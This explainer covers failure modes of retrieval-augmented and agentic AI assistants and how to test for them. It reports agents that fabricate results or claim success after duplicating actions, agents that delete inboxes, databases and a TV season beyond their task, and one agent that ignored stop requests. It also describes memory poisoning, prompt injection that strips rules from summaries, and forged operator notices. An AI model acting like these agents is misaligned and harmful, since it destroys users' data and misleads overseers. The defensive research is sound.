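Search results can be relevant but insufficient to answer a question. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of asking which laboratory had the room that the "404" web error was supposedly named after. A passage explaining what the error means is highly relevant but does not name the laboratory.

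*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer need not be true, so an expired contract can be sufficient. Contradictory passages are insufficient unless something in them resolves the conflict. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgements of sufficiency on 93 per cent of 115 deliberately difficult examples. The check does not require the correct answer, so a live system can use the same kind of check before replying.

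Models declined to answer less often when given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 per cent of questions without passages and 52 per cent with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 18.6 per cent, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4 to 31.2 per cent. Some of this drop is desirable, because the passages made more questions answerable.

The rise in wrong answers is stronger evidence of harm. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open model, answered 10.2 per cent of questions wrongly without context and 66.1 per cent with insufficient context. Questions on which a search fails may be harder than average, which could explain part of the increase. All these models are old by late 2026, so a team should repeat the comparison on its own model.

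Refusing every question with insufficient context would also discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models still answered 35 to 62 per cent of these questions correctly. Sometimes the model had learned the missing fact in training, and sometimes it had only to guess between yes and no. The researchers therefore combined the sufficiency check with the model's self-rated confidence to predict the risk of error, and declined questions where that risk was high. Among the questions still answered, the share answered correctly rose by 2 to 10 per cent, depending on the model and the questions. Training models to reply "I don't know" worked less well, because they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

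Restricting answers to the retrieved text makes more sense for a company assistant than for a general question-answering system. The model is unlikely to have learned a private contract in training, so if it states a penalty that is not in the retrieved text, it is probably guessing. A reply that the assistant found the contract but not the penalty clause would help Ines more.

### Whether accidents belong in a threat catalogue

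OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* already includes some accidents. In one scenario, which involves no attacker, an inaccurate medical chatbot harms patients and its owner loses a lawsuit. The entry also cites a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed travellers and a lawsuit against the airline succeeded. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 edition covers incorrect or incomplete output that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated workflow or an agent.

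The main argument for including accidents in a threat catalogue is that a team could defend against every listed attack and still release an assistant that quotes expired contracts. Accidents can also create openings for attackers. For example, OWASP describes coding assistants that recommend nonexistent software packages. Attackers can publish malicious packages under those names and wait for developers to install them.

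There are also good reasons to keep the lists separate. Security staff know how to restrict permissions and investigate intrusions, but they may not know which contract is current or whether an answer omits an important exception. Measuring search quality requires representative questions, not the worst input an attacker could choose. Putting every wrong answer in a threat catalogue could overwhelm the security team with work that belongs to the people who maintain the documents.

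The Misinformation entry names only a consequence, so a tester who sees only that label does not know whether to examine the index, the reranker or the model. SecureFlag's *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a security-training company's guide to the risk, uses the term for the failure and treats prompt injection and poisoning as separate causes. The Air Canada case shows that a company can lose a lawsuit over a wrong answer without any attack, but OWASP does not identify the technical cause, so the case cannot be counted as a retrieval failure.

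OWASP's 2025 entry also recommends RAG as its first safeguard against misinformation. That advice is reasonable when the search returns good evidence, but Gemma's results suggest that poor retrieval can produce more wrong answers than no retrieval. A catalogue that lists RAG only as a remedy gives teams no reason to test for this.

On balance, retrieval faults belong in the baseline as long as each entry names the stage that failed and assigns the repair to someone who can make it. For the company assistant, "Expired contract still in the index" is a useful entry because the purchasing department can be responsible for the repair, and a tester can check it by comparing the index with the current contracts.

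## Faults of long contexts and stored memory

The assistant can fail to use the right clause even after the search has put it in the context window. The clause may have no effect among so much other text, or it may be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Four faults can cause these failures, and a team can tell them apart by repeating the same request and changing one thing at a time.

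| Fault | What goes wrong | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Position effect | The model overlooks a passage because of where it is in the window | Move the passage and change nothing else |
| Length effect | Accuracy falls as the window fills, although the needed passage is still there | Add irrelevant text and leave the passage where it is |
| Loss through summarising | An instruction or fact is missing from the shortened history | Make the request once with the full history and once with the summary |
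| Early bias | A guess, mistake or planted statement from early in the session steers later steps | Remove or correct the early text and repeat the later steps |

When a model misses text because of its position or the length of the context, the text is still in the window, so a better model may solve the problem. If summarising has removed a rule, even a perfect model cannot follow it.

### Position

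In 2023, Liu and colleagues described how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant text appears in its input. According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, with a severe dip for GPT-3.5 and Claude when that text was in the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop for GPT-3.5 at more than 20 percentage points.

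The effect is now small in large models. Li and colleagues gave each model 20 documents per question, one of which contained the answer, and tested that document in five positions. Over 500 English questions, accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. Two points is about ten questions, which could be chance. The difference was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Accuracy varied less across positions when DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering.

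This test was fairly easy, because the other 19 documents were random and mostly irrelevant to the question. *General Decision Models* (2026) still found a dip in the middle for all three models it tested, at lengths of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. For standing rules, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) compared five positions in a file and detected no effect, though it could have missed a small one. A team with a large model and English documents probably gains little from reordering them. Teams that use small models or work in other languages should test whether position matters.

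### Length

The effect of length is harder to study on its own, because longer inputs usually contain more misleading material as well. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, dealt with this by putting the evidence first, the question last and padding in between. When multiple-choice questions were padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the evidence exactly for 97 per cent of the problems, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2 per cent. Even when the padding was 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, though none on simple sums. These models are old, but the experiment showed that a model can find a passage and still fail to use it.

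*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tests the effects of length and conflicting information separately. On four of the five small open models it tested, neutral padding left accuracy at 97 to 100 per cent. A single statement that gave a conflicting value for the requested item multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. The two results are compatible with each other because these models only had to look up a value, whereas Du and colleagues' questions often required reasoning afterwards. If larger models behave similarly, one superseded contract in the context window could harm the company assistant's answers more than fifty pages of unrelated mail.

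Newer models accept far longer inputs, but how much accuracy they lose on them depends heavily on the task. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) tested whether models can follow chains of citations between papers described in the input. Accuracy fell as the chains got longer. When the path contained 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions, mostly because they answered "no". Tran and Saparov conclude that models often stop searching before they reach the answer, even though the input contains every fact they need.

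Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, found a similar pattern in word lists of about 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on several simple searches. Accuracy generally collapsed when the researchers added near-miss decoys or asked questions that required checking every candidate, even though the lists did not get longer.

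Performance on some tasks still drops clearly as the context gets longer. Agentpedia reports scores from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for a test that involves tracing links through a network. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. On an easier version that asks only for direct links, it scored 97.5 with a million tokens.

Results on ordinary documents are mixed. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that 26 models lost a median of 10.4 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Most also invented more answers about things that were not in the documents. One model lost nothing, while Llama 3.1, one of the old models in the group, lost more than 25 points. *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tested 18 models on online discussions, found a weak trend of 0.07 points per 1,000 tokens, which would come to almost 7 points over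 the same 96,000 extra tokens if it continued that far.

A large current model should therefore easily answer Ines's question about one penalty clause, as long as nothing else in the context window contradicts the clause. Comparing every supplier email with the contract is much riskier.

### How a restriction disappears

A long-running agent eventually produces more text than its window can hold. The code then replaces older history with a summary, a process called compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine and says that agent systems trigger it well before the window is full. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, give 90 to 95 per cent of the window as the usual trigger. *RECAP* (2026) sets out a typical procedure:

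1. The code pauses the task and asks the model for a handoff summary of its progress, decisions, constraints, important data and remaining steps.
2. The model writes the summary without calling any tools.
3. The code opens a new context with the original task, the summary, and the latest action and its result.
4. The code discards everything else, including any previous summary, and the agent continues.

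Under this procedure, a restriction in the original task always survives, but one that the user adds later survives only if the model includes it in every summary from then on. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) calls a summary a prediction of what the rest of the session will need. If a rule has not yet prevented anything, the model can easily assume that it will not be needed.

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, reported such a loss in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and to wait for her approval before acting. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting mail in bulk, and Yue had to run to her computer to stop it. Hundreds of emails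 were deleted, according to the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

This explanation rests on Yue's own account. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed something. Compaction also does not explain why the agent kept deleting emails after three messages telling it to stop.

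### How often restrictions are lost

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted email without approval before compaction, but did so in 30 sessions after it. The summary omitted the restriction in 75 sessions, 28 of which (37 per cent) ended in unauthorised deletions. It kept the restriction in the other 25, of which 2 (8 per cent) ended that way.

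*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar effect across seven models. None broke a rule while it was visible in the full history, but after compaction they broke rules in 30 per cent of runs. The results for GLM-5.1 are the clearest evidence that the missing rule was responsible. The model never broke the rule when given a full history of 5,900 tokens, but broke it 60 per cent of the time when given a summary without the rule. When Chen put the rule back in the same summary, violations fell to zero.

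Chen deliberately forced the summaries to be short, so the 30 per cent figure is not a typical rate for live systems. Summaries kept the rules 88 per cent of the time with a 300-word limit and 23 per cent of the time with a 15-word limit. Violations rose by 50 points for company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 for general safety norms, which models also learn in training.

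Ordinary performance tests can miss this loss. Salle and colleagues ran long research and programming tasks and found that more frequent compaction barely changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one programming benchmark, the instructions included three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted 0.92 of the three on average, and the tenth omitted 1.93. If every summary lost the same share of the remaining rules, only about 3 per cent would be left after ten summaries, but 36 per cent were. Differences between models probably explain much of this gap. Summaries by Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules on average and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, so some models lose nearly all the rules at once while others keep most of them. The experiment does not show that lost rules caused cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

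Salle and colleagues also examined 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary omitted 6.2 per cent of instructions about what to build, 35.9 per cent of those about how to work, and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its files what it was building, but an instruction such as "don't touch the payroll folder" may exist only in the conversation.

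Overall, 81 per cent of these real instructions survived, compared with an average of 17 per cent in Wang and colleagues' main tests. Wang and colleagues usually inserted a restriction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of unrelated material and relied mainly on open models, which makes losses more likely. Even for a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, retention ranged from 6.7 to 98 per cent depending on the conditions, so a company cannot assume that a published rate applies to its own assistant.

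### When early content misleads

A summary can also present a tentative plan as settled. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a friend the film titles the friend requested. The model's summary gives the next step as sending the whole list, and the agent then sends titles the friend never asked for. After compaction, the agent cannot distinguish the model's own plan from a fact established by a tool. Most of the 29 compaction prompts surveyed in the paper call for decisions and next steps, so summaries will often contain such plans.

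Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Microsoft calls this session context contamination when it happens within one session. In memory poisoning, the agent saves the attacker's text and retrieves it in later sessions. Microsoft's red team observed memory poisoning "at high frequency", often combined with indirect prompt injection, and found session contamination highly effective and difficult to detect. Microsoft gives no rates for either.

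*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers four attacks on AI agents, including memory poisoning, that separate research teams published within about ten days in July. These disclosures are evidence that such attacks are feasible, but not that criminals are using them.

An attacker can also try to get a rule left out of a summary. Chen tested this by planting text in material that the agent reads. Across the seven models, a fixed wording did no more damage than ordinary compaction, with violations in 28 per cent of runs. Choosing the best of several wordings for each model was much more effective, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's violation rate from zero to 65 per cent.

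### Why checking each step is not enough

Suppose a supplier's email falsely presents an attacker as an outside auditor who now receives all delivery summaries, and the assistant saves this as a note. A month later, Ines asks the assistant to send the latest summary to everyone concerned. The assistant retrieves the note and sends the summary to the attacker as well.

The attack is visible only when someone connects its three steps. A filter on incoming mail would find a routine business message, a check on the saved note would find a contact detail, and a check on the outgoing email would find a recipient from the assistant's memory in a task that Ines had requested. Microsoft concludes that detecting session contamination requires analysing behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems it tested could not do. Even whole-session analysis would miss this attack, because the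 planting and the leak happen in different sessions.

Stored memory also makes the attack success rate per email misleading. If one in 50 hostile emails produces a saved note, the rate is only 2 per cent. But if 30 later requests retrieve that note, it affects all 30.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to restate the restriction after compaction. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, this cut the share of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 per cent. The remaining failures may have occurred because some summaries had already redefined the task as deleting mail, so the restated rule conflicted with the plan. Users can only restate the restriction if they know that compaction has happened, and many agents may not tell them.

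Stronger evidence supports keeping rules outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any restriction to a separate list, which the code attached to every new summary. The list retained more than 90 per cent of restrictions. Compliance rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50 per cent. The small model reads only the user's messages, so a stranger's email cannot add to the list directly, but the method also misses legitimate rules that arrive in documents.

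Chen's version, which reinserts each rule verbatim after every compaction, reduced violations to zero on all seven models. It added only about 47 tokens, and the agents still completed 99 per cent of permitted actions. Its main weakness was that a forged notice from the system's operator, stating that the rules no longer applied, caused violations in 17 per cent of runs. Adding a warning that conversation text could not override the rules reduced this only to 10 per cent. Chen found no loss when a rule was in a system message that the software preserved, so permanent company rules belong there. For an action as serious as deleting an inbox, the code should also require approval, because that limit works even if the rule is missing from the model's context.

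Provenance records, which store where each passage came from, address early bias and poisoned memory. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* proposes removing summary entries that the original history does not support. That could catch an invented plan, but not a false statement from an attacker's email, because the email is itself part of the history. The record therefore also has to identify who wrote the source. In the auditor example, if a label traced the note to a supplier's email, the code could ask Ines before using the address. The label would have to stay with the information through every summary, even when the model merges several sources into one sentence. Microsoft recommends tracking provenance and separating trusted from retrieved content, but reports no measurements of how much either helps.

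Microsoft also recommends limiting how much outside content can influence a session. Wang and colleagues' results give some indirect support for shorter sessions, because retention in one set of agent conversations reached about 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens and declined as the history grew towards 100,000. However, compacting earlier means compacting more often. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at a limit of 160,000 tokens, but no more than about twice at 380,000. Chen found that violations rose from zero to 78 per cent over four rounds of compaction.

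Starting a new session, with the user's restrictions copied word for word, is therefore probably safer than continuing to summarise a long one. A new session clears contamination from the context window but leaves poisoned notes in long-term memory. Deleting them requires finding every note that came from a suspect source, which again depends on provenance records.

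## Faults of the tool loop

Even when the assistant's context is clean, it can mail Ines's summary to the warehouse twice if a tool's reply is late or missing. This is one of five tool-loop faults that can happen without an attacker.

| Fault | What happens | In the company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Endless loop | The agent keeps calling the model or a tool, and nothing outside the model forces it to stop | The shipment page comes back empty, and the assistant reloads it all night |
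| Repeated action | A confirmation arrives late or never, and the agent acts again | The warehouse receives the summary twice |
| Wrong repair | The agent misreads an error and "fixes" something that was working | The assistant mistakes a failed login for a full mailbox and deletes old mail |
| False result passed on | A tool returns incomplete or wrong data, and the agent reports it as fact | The assistant adds up half of the supplier's invoices and gives Ines the total |
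| Excess permission | The agent makes a correct call with more permission than the task needs | To mark a delivery as received, the assistant uses an account that can also delete orders |

Excess permission may do no harm by itself, but it determines how much damage the other four faults can do.

### The arithmetic of long runs

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent and the agent repairs none of them, the whole task succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50 = 0.605). If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes:

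task success = (1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))^50

Repairing half the errors raises the success rate to 78 per cent, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 95 per cent. Success is also higher if errors share a cause, such as an expired password, because they then cluster in fewer runs.

An agent's ability to recover from tool errors may matter more than the number of errors it makes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) analysed Claude Sonnet 4.6's work on a business software platform and found similar rates of tool errors in successful and failed tasks. The agent generally recovered from single errors, and tasks failed because it stopped making progress. However, an agent can repair only the errors that it notices and can reverse, and it cannot reverse sending an email.

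Cost grows faster than the number of steps, because the model rereads the whole context each time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total input over N steps, where P is the length of the first input and T is the number of tokens that each step adds:

total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

With 50 steps and both P and T at 2,000 tokens, the total is 100,000 + 2,450,000, or 2.55 million tokens. Doubling the run to 100 steps almost quadruples the total, to 10.1 million. Adding five steps for retries after errors would raise the 50-step total to 3.08 million, 21 per cent more input for 10 per cent more steps.

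Caching reduces the bill because many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 100,000 new tokens cost the full amount and the other 2.45 million cost as much as 245,000, so the bill falls by 86 per cent. The saving shrinks if the code rewrites earlier context or the cache expires between steps. Caching does not affect the success rate, since the model still reads the same text.

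Shortening an agent's history saves money, but it can remove information the task needs. In reruns with two providers, Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21 to 36 per cent, even after cache discounts. Of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed 10 or 11 with a compressed history but only 2 when the code deleted the history.

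### Endless loops and cost attacks

A tool loop is faulty when no limit covers the whole repeated path. Repetition itself is often normal, for example when an agent checks whether a file has arrived. Hou, Wang and colleagues built a program that searches source code for repeated paths without such a limit and ran it on 6,549 agent projects (*When Agents Do Not Stop*, 2026). Manual review confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects. Unlimited retries accounted for 25 per cent, unlimited tool calls for 24 per cent and conversations between agents with no limit on turns for 21 per cent.

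One fault was in an assistant that NVIDIA published as a template. If the model returned an empty reply, the code added a message asking for a real answer and called the model again, with no limit on attempts. Each attempt lengthened the context, so each retry used more tokens than the last. Hou and colleagues found these faults by reading code, so the count doesn't show how many had caused a runaway loop. Their program also missed at least seven other faults.

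*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents of runaway bills from public reports between 2023 and 2026, some with losses in the thousands of dollars. Khan searched specifically for overspending, so the collection does not measure how common it is. Even a spending limit can fail when one agent delegates to several others, because each may check the shared budget before the others' spending is recorded. In Khan's test of this arrangement, agents overspent an unprotected budget in all 30 runs, but never did so when a counter handled requests one at a time.

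Step limits stop endless loops, but a task still fails if the agent reaches the limit before finishing. *UniACE* (2026) found that 32.4 per cent of GPT-5-mini's failures and 24.5 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's came from reaching the step limit, while timeouts caused under 5 per cent of failures for every model. Some of the runs that reached the step limit might have succeeded with more steps.

An attacker can run up a similar bill on purpose. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, modified tool servers so that an agent had to make several calls, each containing a long, useless list, before it received the real result. The user still got a correct answer and so had little reason to complain. Across six models and 464 queries, average output tokens per query rose by a factor of 66 to 658, depending on the model and the set of queries. The highest figure partly reflects a very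 low baseline of 87 tokens, which rose to 57,255.

The increase was much smaller in a more realistic setting. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes a similar attack through a malicious add-on for the OpenClaw agent, and Zhang and colleagues put its effect at six to seven times the normal token use. Their own attacks, over 243 runs, produced a total input of up to 14,293 times the first input. That ratio overstates the attack's effect, because long harmless runs also have high ratios, such as 1,275 for the 50-step example above. Their dollar figures are more useful, with the most expensive attack session at $3.40 and the most expensive harmless one at 2.5 cents.

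An operator cannot tell an attack from a fault by the bill alone. One test is to repeat the task with a clean copy of the suspect tool. If the long chain of calls disappears, the suspect tool's replies caused it, but that tool may be broken rather than malicious. The difference matters because an attacker, unlike a fault, can adapt to a new limit by staying just below it and spreading the cost over many sessions.

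OWASP's Unbounded Consumption covers both causes, as well as the separate problem of copying a model through mass queries. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request can turn into hundreds of operations, so a limit on chat messages is no longer enough. The limit has to cover the model calls, tool calls and retries that follow each message.

### Actions repeated after a timeout

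When an agent's request to send an email times out, the agent knows only that no reply arrived in time. The mail server may never have received the request, may have sent the email and lost the confirmation, or may still be working on it. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how nine recent models handle this uncertainty. The agents used simulated services, such as billing and email, and had instructions to perform every action exactly once. Li compared the agents' work in 25,930 runs with a record of what the services had done.

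| Fault that Li introduced | Runs in which the six strongest models duplicated the action |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but the confirmation was lost | 0.5% |
| The service acted but reported a server error | 8% |
| The request was still under way after the timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The strongest models did well on the first fault because they checked whether the action had happened before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18 per cent of runs, and in 47 per cent when the service reported a misleading error. Checking fails when the original request is still under way, because the agent finds nothing, sends a second request, and both take effect.

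Li proves that checking cannot guarantee that an agent avoids both duplicates and omissions unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. If the first request is lost, the agent must eventually send another to complete the task. A delayed request looks the same as a lost one until it takes effect, so the agent will also send another when the first is only delayed. Waiting longer helps, but slowly. With delays of up to two hours, a rule that waited an hour before checking avoided both errors in 84 per cent of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

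The better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same each time the agent sends the same request. The service carries out the request for each key only once and returns the original result for any repeat. When Li made keys available for every action that could cause a duplicate, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry.

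Ordinary code can create the key so that the model doesn't have to remember it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent, the action, its contents and the current time period. A retry in the next period would get a different key, so it is safer to save the first key and reuse it.

Agents duplicated 13 per cent of the actions they had no way to check and about 30 per cent of comparable actions they could check. The rate was lower without a check because the agents usually asked a human operator instead. Agents also reported success in 90 per cent of the runs that contained a duplicate, so the company needs the mail server's records to count duplicate emails.

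### False results passed on as fact

Agents handle an obvious failure better than a plausible but incomplete result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduced faults into 2,100 runs by four agents. Depending on the agent, 6 to 26 per cent of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The rate was 38 per cent when a tool returned only part of the data and 15 per cent when it denied access. In one run, an agent received half of the rows and reported revenue of $32,000, although the correct total was $48,750.

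Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper contrast with Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model. It never gave a dishonest answer under their standard prompt when the tool reported an error, but 45 per cent of answers were dishonest when the tool reported success and had blacked out the value. The dishonest answers included some that repeated the unusable text as if it were the value, as well as invented numbers.

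Sethi and colleagues then added a one-sentence instruction telling the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering. This cut dishonest answers from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent across all the faults. The instruction works well when the data is visibly unusable, but the model may miss missing records, because half a list of invoices can look complete.

Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared answers with the tool results, partly with ordinary code. It reduced false answers from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. One of its checks recalculates totals from the rows the agent received, so it would accept the $32,000 figure. Catching that error requires information from outside the result, such as the number of rows the database should have returned.

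### Why groups of agents fail

A false result can spread when one agent hands its work to another. The best-known study of multi-agent systems is the 2025 MAST project by Cemri and colleagues. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the project analysed more than 200 runs on seven frameworks and attributed 41.8 per cent of failures to poor specifications, 36.9 per cent to misalignment between agents and 21.3 per cent to inadequate checking. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) puts the project's dataset at more than 1,600 runs, so the percentages may come from an earlier, smaller version. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own agents and attributed 15.7 per cent of failures to repeating steps without progress.

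*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed discussions among agents and allowed each failure to have several causes. Agents failed to correct a mistake in 94.9 per cent of these discussions and made a faulty group decision in 83.4 per cent. At least one error also appeared in 91.2 per cent of the 500 successful discussions examined. Reasoning errors were equally common in successes and failures, but problems with recovery were 2.6 times as common in failures.

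In one common sequence, agents agreed too early and were then 2.8 times as likely as in comparable rounds to ignore a tool result that could have corrected them. Giving agents access to retrieved evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent, but increasing a group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The agents were open models debating answers, so these figures may differ for agents that divide up practical work.

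### Excessive agency and destructive actions

One of the best-documented losses came from an agent's mistaken attempt to fix a problem. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had a task that concerned only a test environment. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) says that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume.

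The permission came from an access token that the agent found in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it was valid for any operation, including deletion (*TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*). According to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), the hosting company, Railway, did not ask for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

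A token limited to domain changes would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent concluded about the error. Separate backups would have made the loss much less serious. Railway later recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

A Swedish reality show reportedly suffered a similar loss that October. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, says an AI agent deleted the final cut of the whole season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server. Read-only access to the finished episodes would have prevented this, though the reports don't make clear what the agent's task was.

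OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* names three root causes, and the PocketOS case fits all of them. The agent could issue deletion commands that its task did not require (excessive functionality), the token was valid for everything (excessive permissions), and nobody had to confirm the deletion (excessive autonomy). The entry applies whether the model went wrong because of a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake.

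Agents also exceed their instructions without running into an error. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised actions in 19.5 per cent of harmless coding tasks over 10,000 runs. The study concentrated on scenarios likely to produce this behaviour, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as an authorisation fault, because users rarely list everything an agent must leave alone.

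OWASP's Excessive Agency category doesn't fit duplicate actions well. An assistant that emails a warehouse needs permission to do so, and removing it would stop the first message as well as the duplicate. A team that relies on OWASP's list should add an entry for repeated actions, with idempotency keys as the main remedy.

### Approvals that people can use

Red teams have often found that requiring human approval is not enough to remedy excessive autonomy. Users also seldom refuse. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of requests, though most of those requests may be harmless.

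Microsoft recommends requiring stricter approval for actions that are harder to reverse or could cause wider damage. The company assistant could then read a contract without asking, but would need Ines's consent to delete a folder or send mail to a new outside address. Ordinary code should determine when the assistant must ask for consent.

Microsoft also recommends building the approval summary from the actual tool calls. An agent might describe its next step as "share the delivery update" even though the call would send three attachments to an outside address. Ines should see the address and the attachments. If the agent combines several actions in one request, the code should separate them so she can refuse one and allow the rest. Microsoft reports no measurements of how well these changes work.

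Even an accurate summary of a tool call may not reveal its effect. Wu and colleagues cite a standard command for clearing temporary files, which deletes whatever the project's settings specify, even the source code. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment and records which files it changes and which connections it attempts. A second model compares these effects with the user's request, and Caper then keeps the changes or restores the previous state.

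Harm occurred in 6.7 per cent of 682 coding tasks with Caper, and in at least 14.8 per cent with each of six other systems. In 102 tasks that hid the harmful behaviour inside a tool, the rate was 7.8 per cent with Caper and at least 35.3 per cent with each of the others. Caper blocked only 1 per cent of matching harmless tasks. Each system attempted each task once, so chance could explain small differences, but the differences here are large.

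Caper can undo only changes inside its isolated environment, which has no outside network access. It can detect an attempt to send an email but could not recall one that had gone out. The company assistant's code could hold each message to a new outside recipient for a few minutes, giving Ines time to cancel it.

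## Turning catalogue entries into tests

To turn a catalogue entry such as "prompt injection" into a test, a team has to specify what it is protecting, how the attack or error would reach the system, and which result would count as a failure.

### From entry to test

**The team chooses the entries that apply.** The company assistant reads strangers' email, searches contracts, keeps notes and sends mail, so all five classes apply to it. Published tests can save some work. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* reached version 1.0 in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP's guide has 32 tests: 14 for applications, seven for models, six for infrastructure and five for data. Indirect prompt injection, data leaks and resource exhaustion each have a test. None of the test titles mentions long contexts or repeated actions, so the team would probably have to write those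 tests itself.

**Each test should name the asset and the channel.** In a test for a leak by email, the asset might be a price list. The attack comes in through a supplier's email, and the data goes out through the mail tool. One catalogue entry usually needs several tests, because the same email could also cause the price list to leak through a web address or an image in the answer.

**A test should state the forbidden outcome in a form that a program can check.** For example, a program can check "During this task, no message goes to any address except the warehouse's" against the mail server's record, whereas "The assistant must not leak confidential data" is too vague to check automatically. The first rule restricts the destination rather than the content because an agent can disguise a secret. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends pairing every attack with its own detection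 method, and notes that checking for effects in other systems usually works better than scanning the model's output.

A matched run compares a clean version of a test with a poisoned one. The request, the contract and the rest of the mailbox stay the same, and only one email differs. The poisoned email should arrive by the same route as real mail, so that it passes through the real filters. A dummy mail server can record outgoing messages without delivering them. For tests of the document store, the OWASP AI Exchange advises uploading the poisoned document in the normal way and confirming that the search returns it before testing the model's response. Without that check, a model that never received the document may appear to have resisted it.

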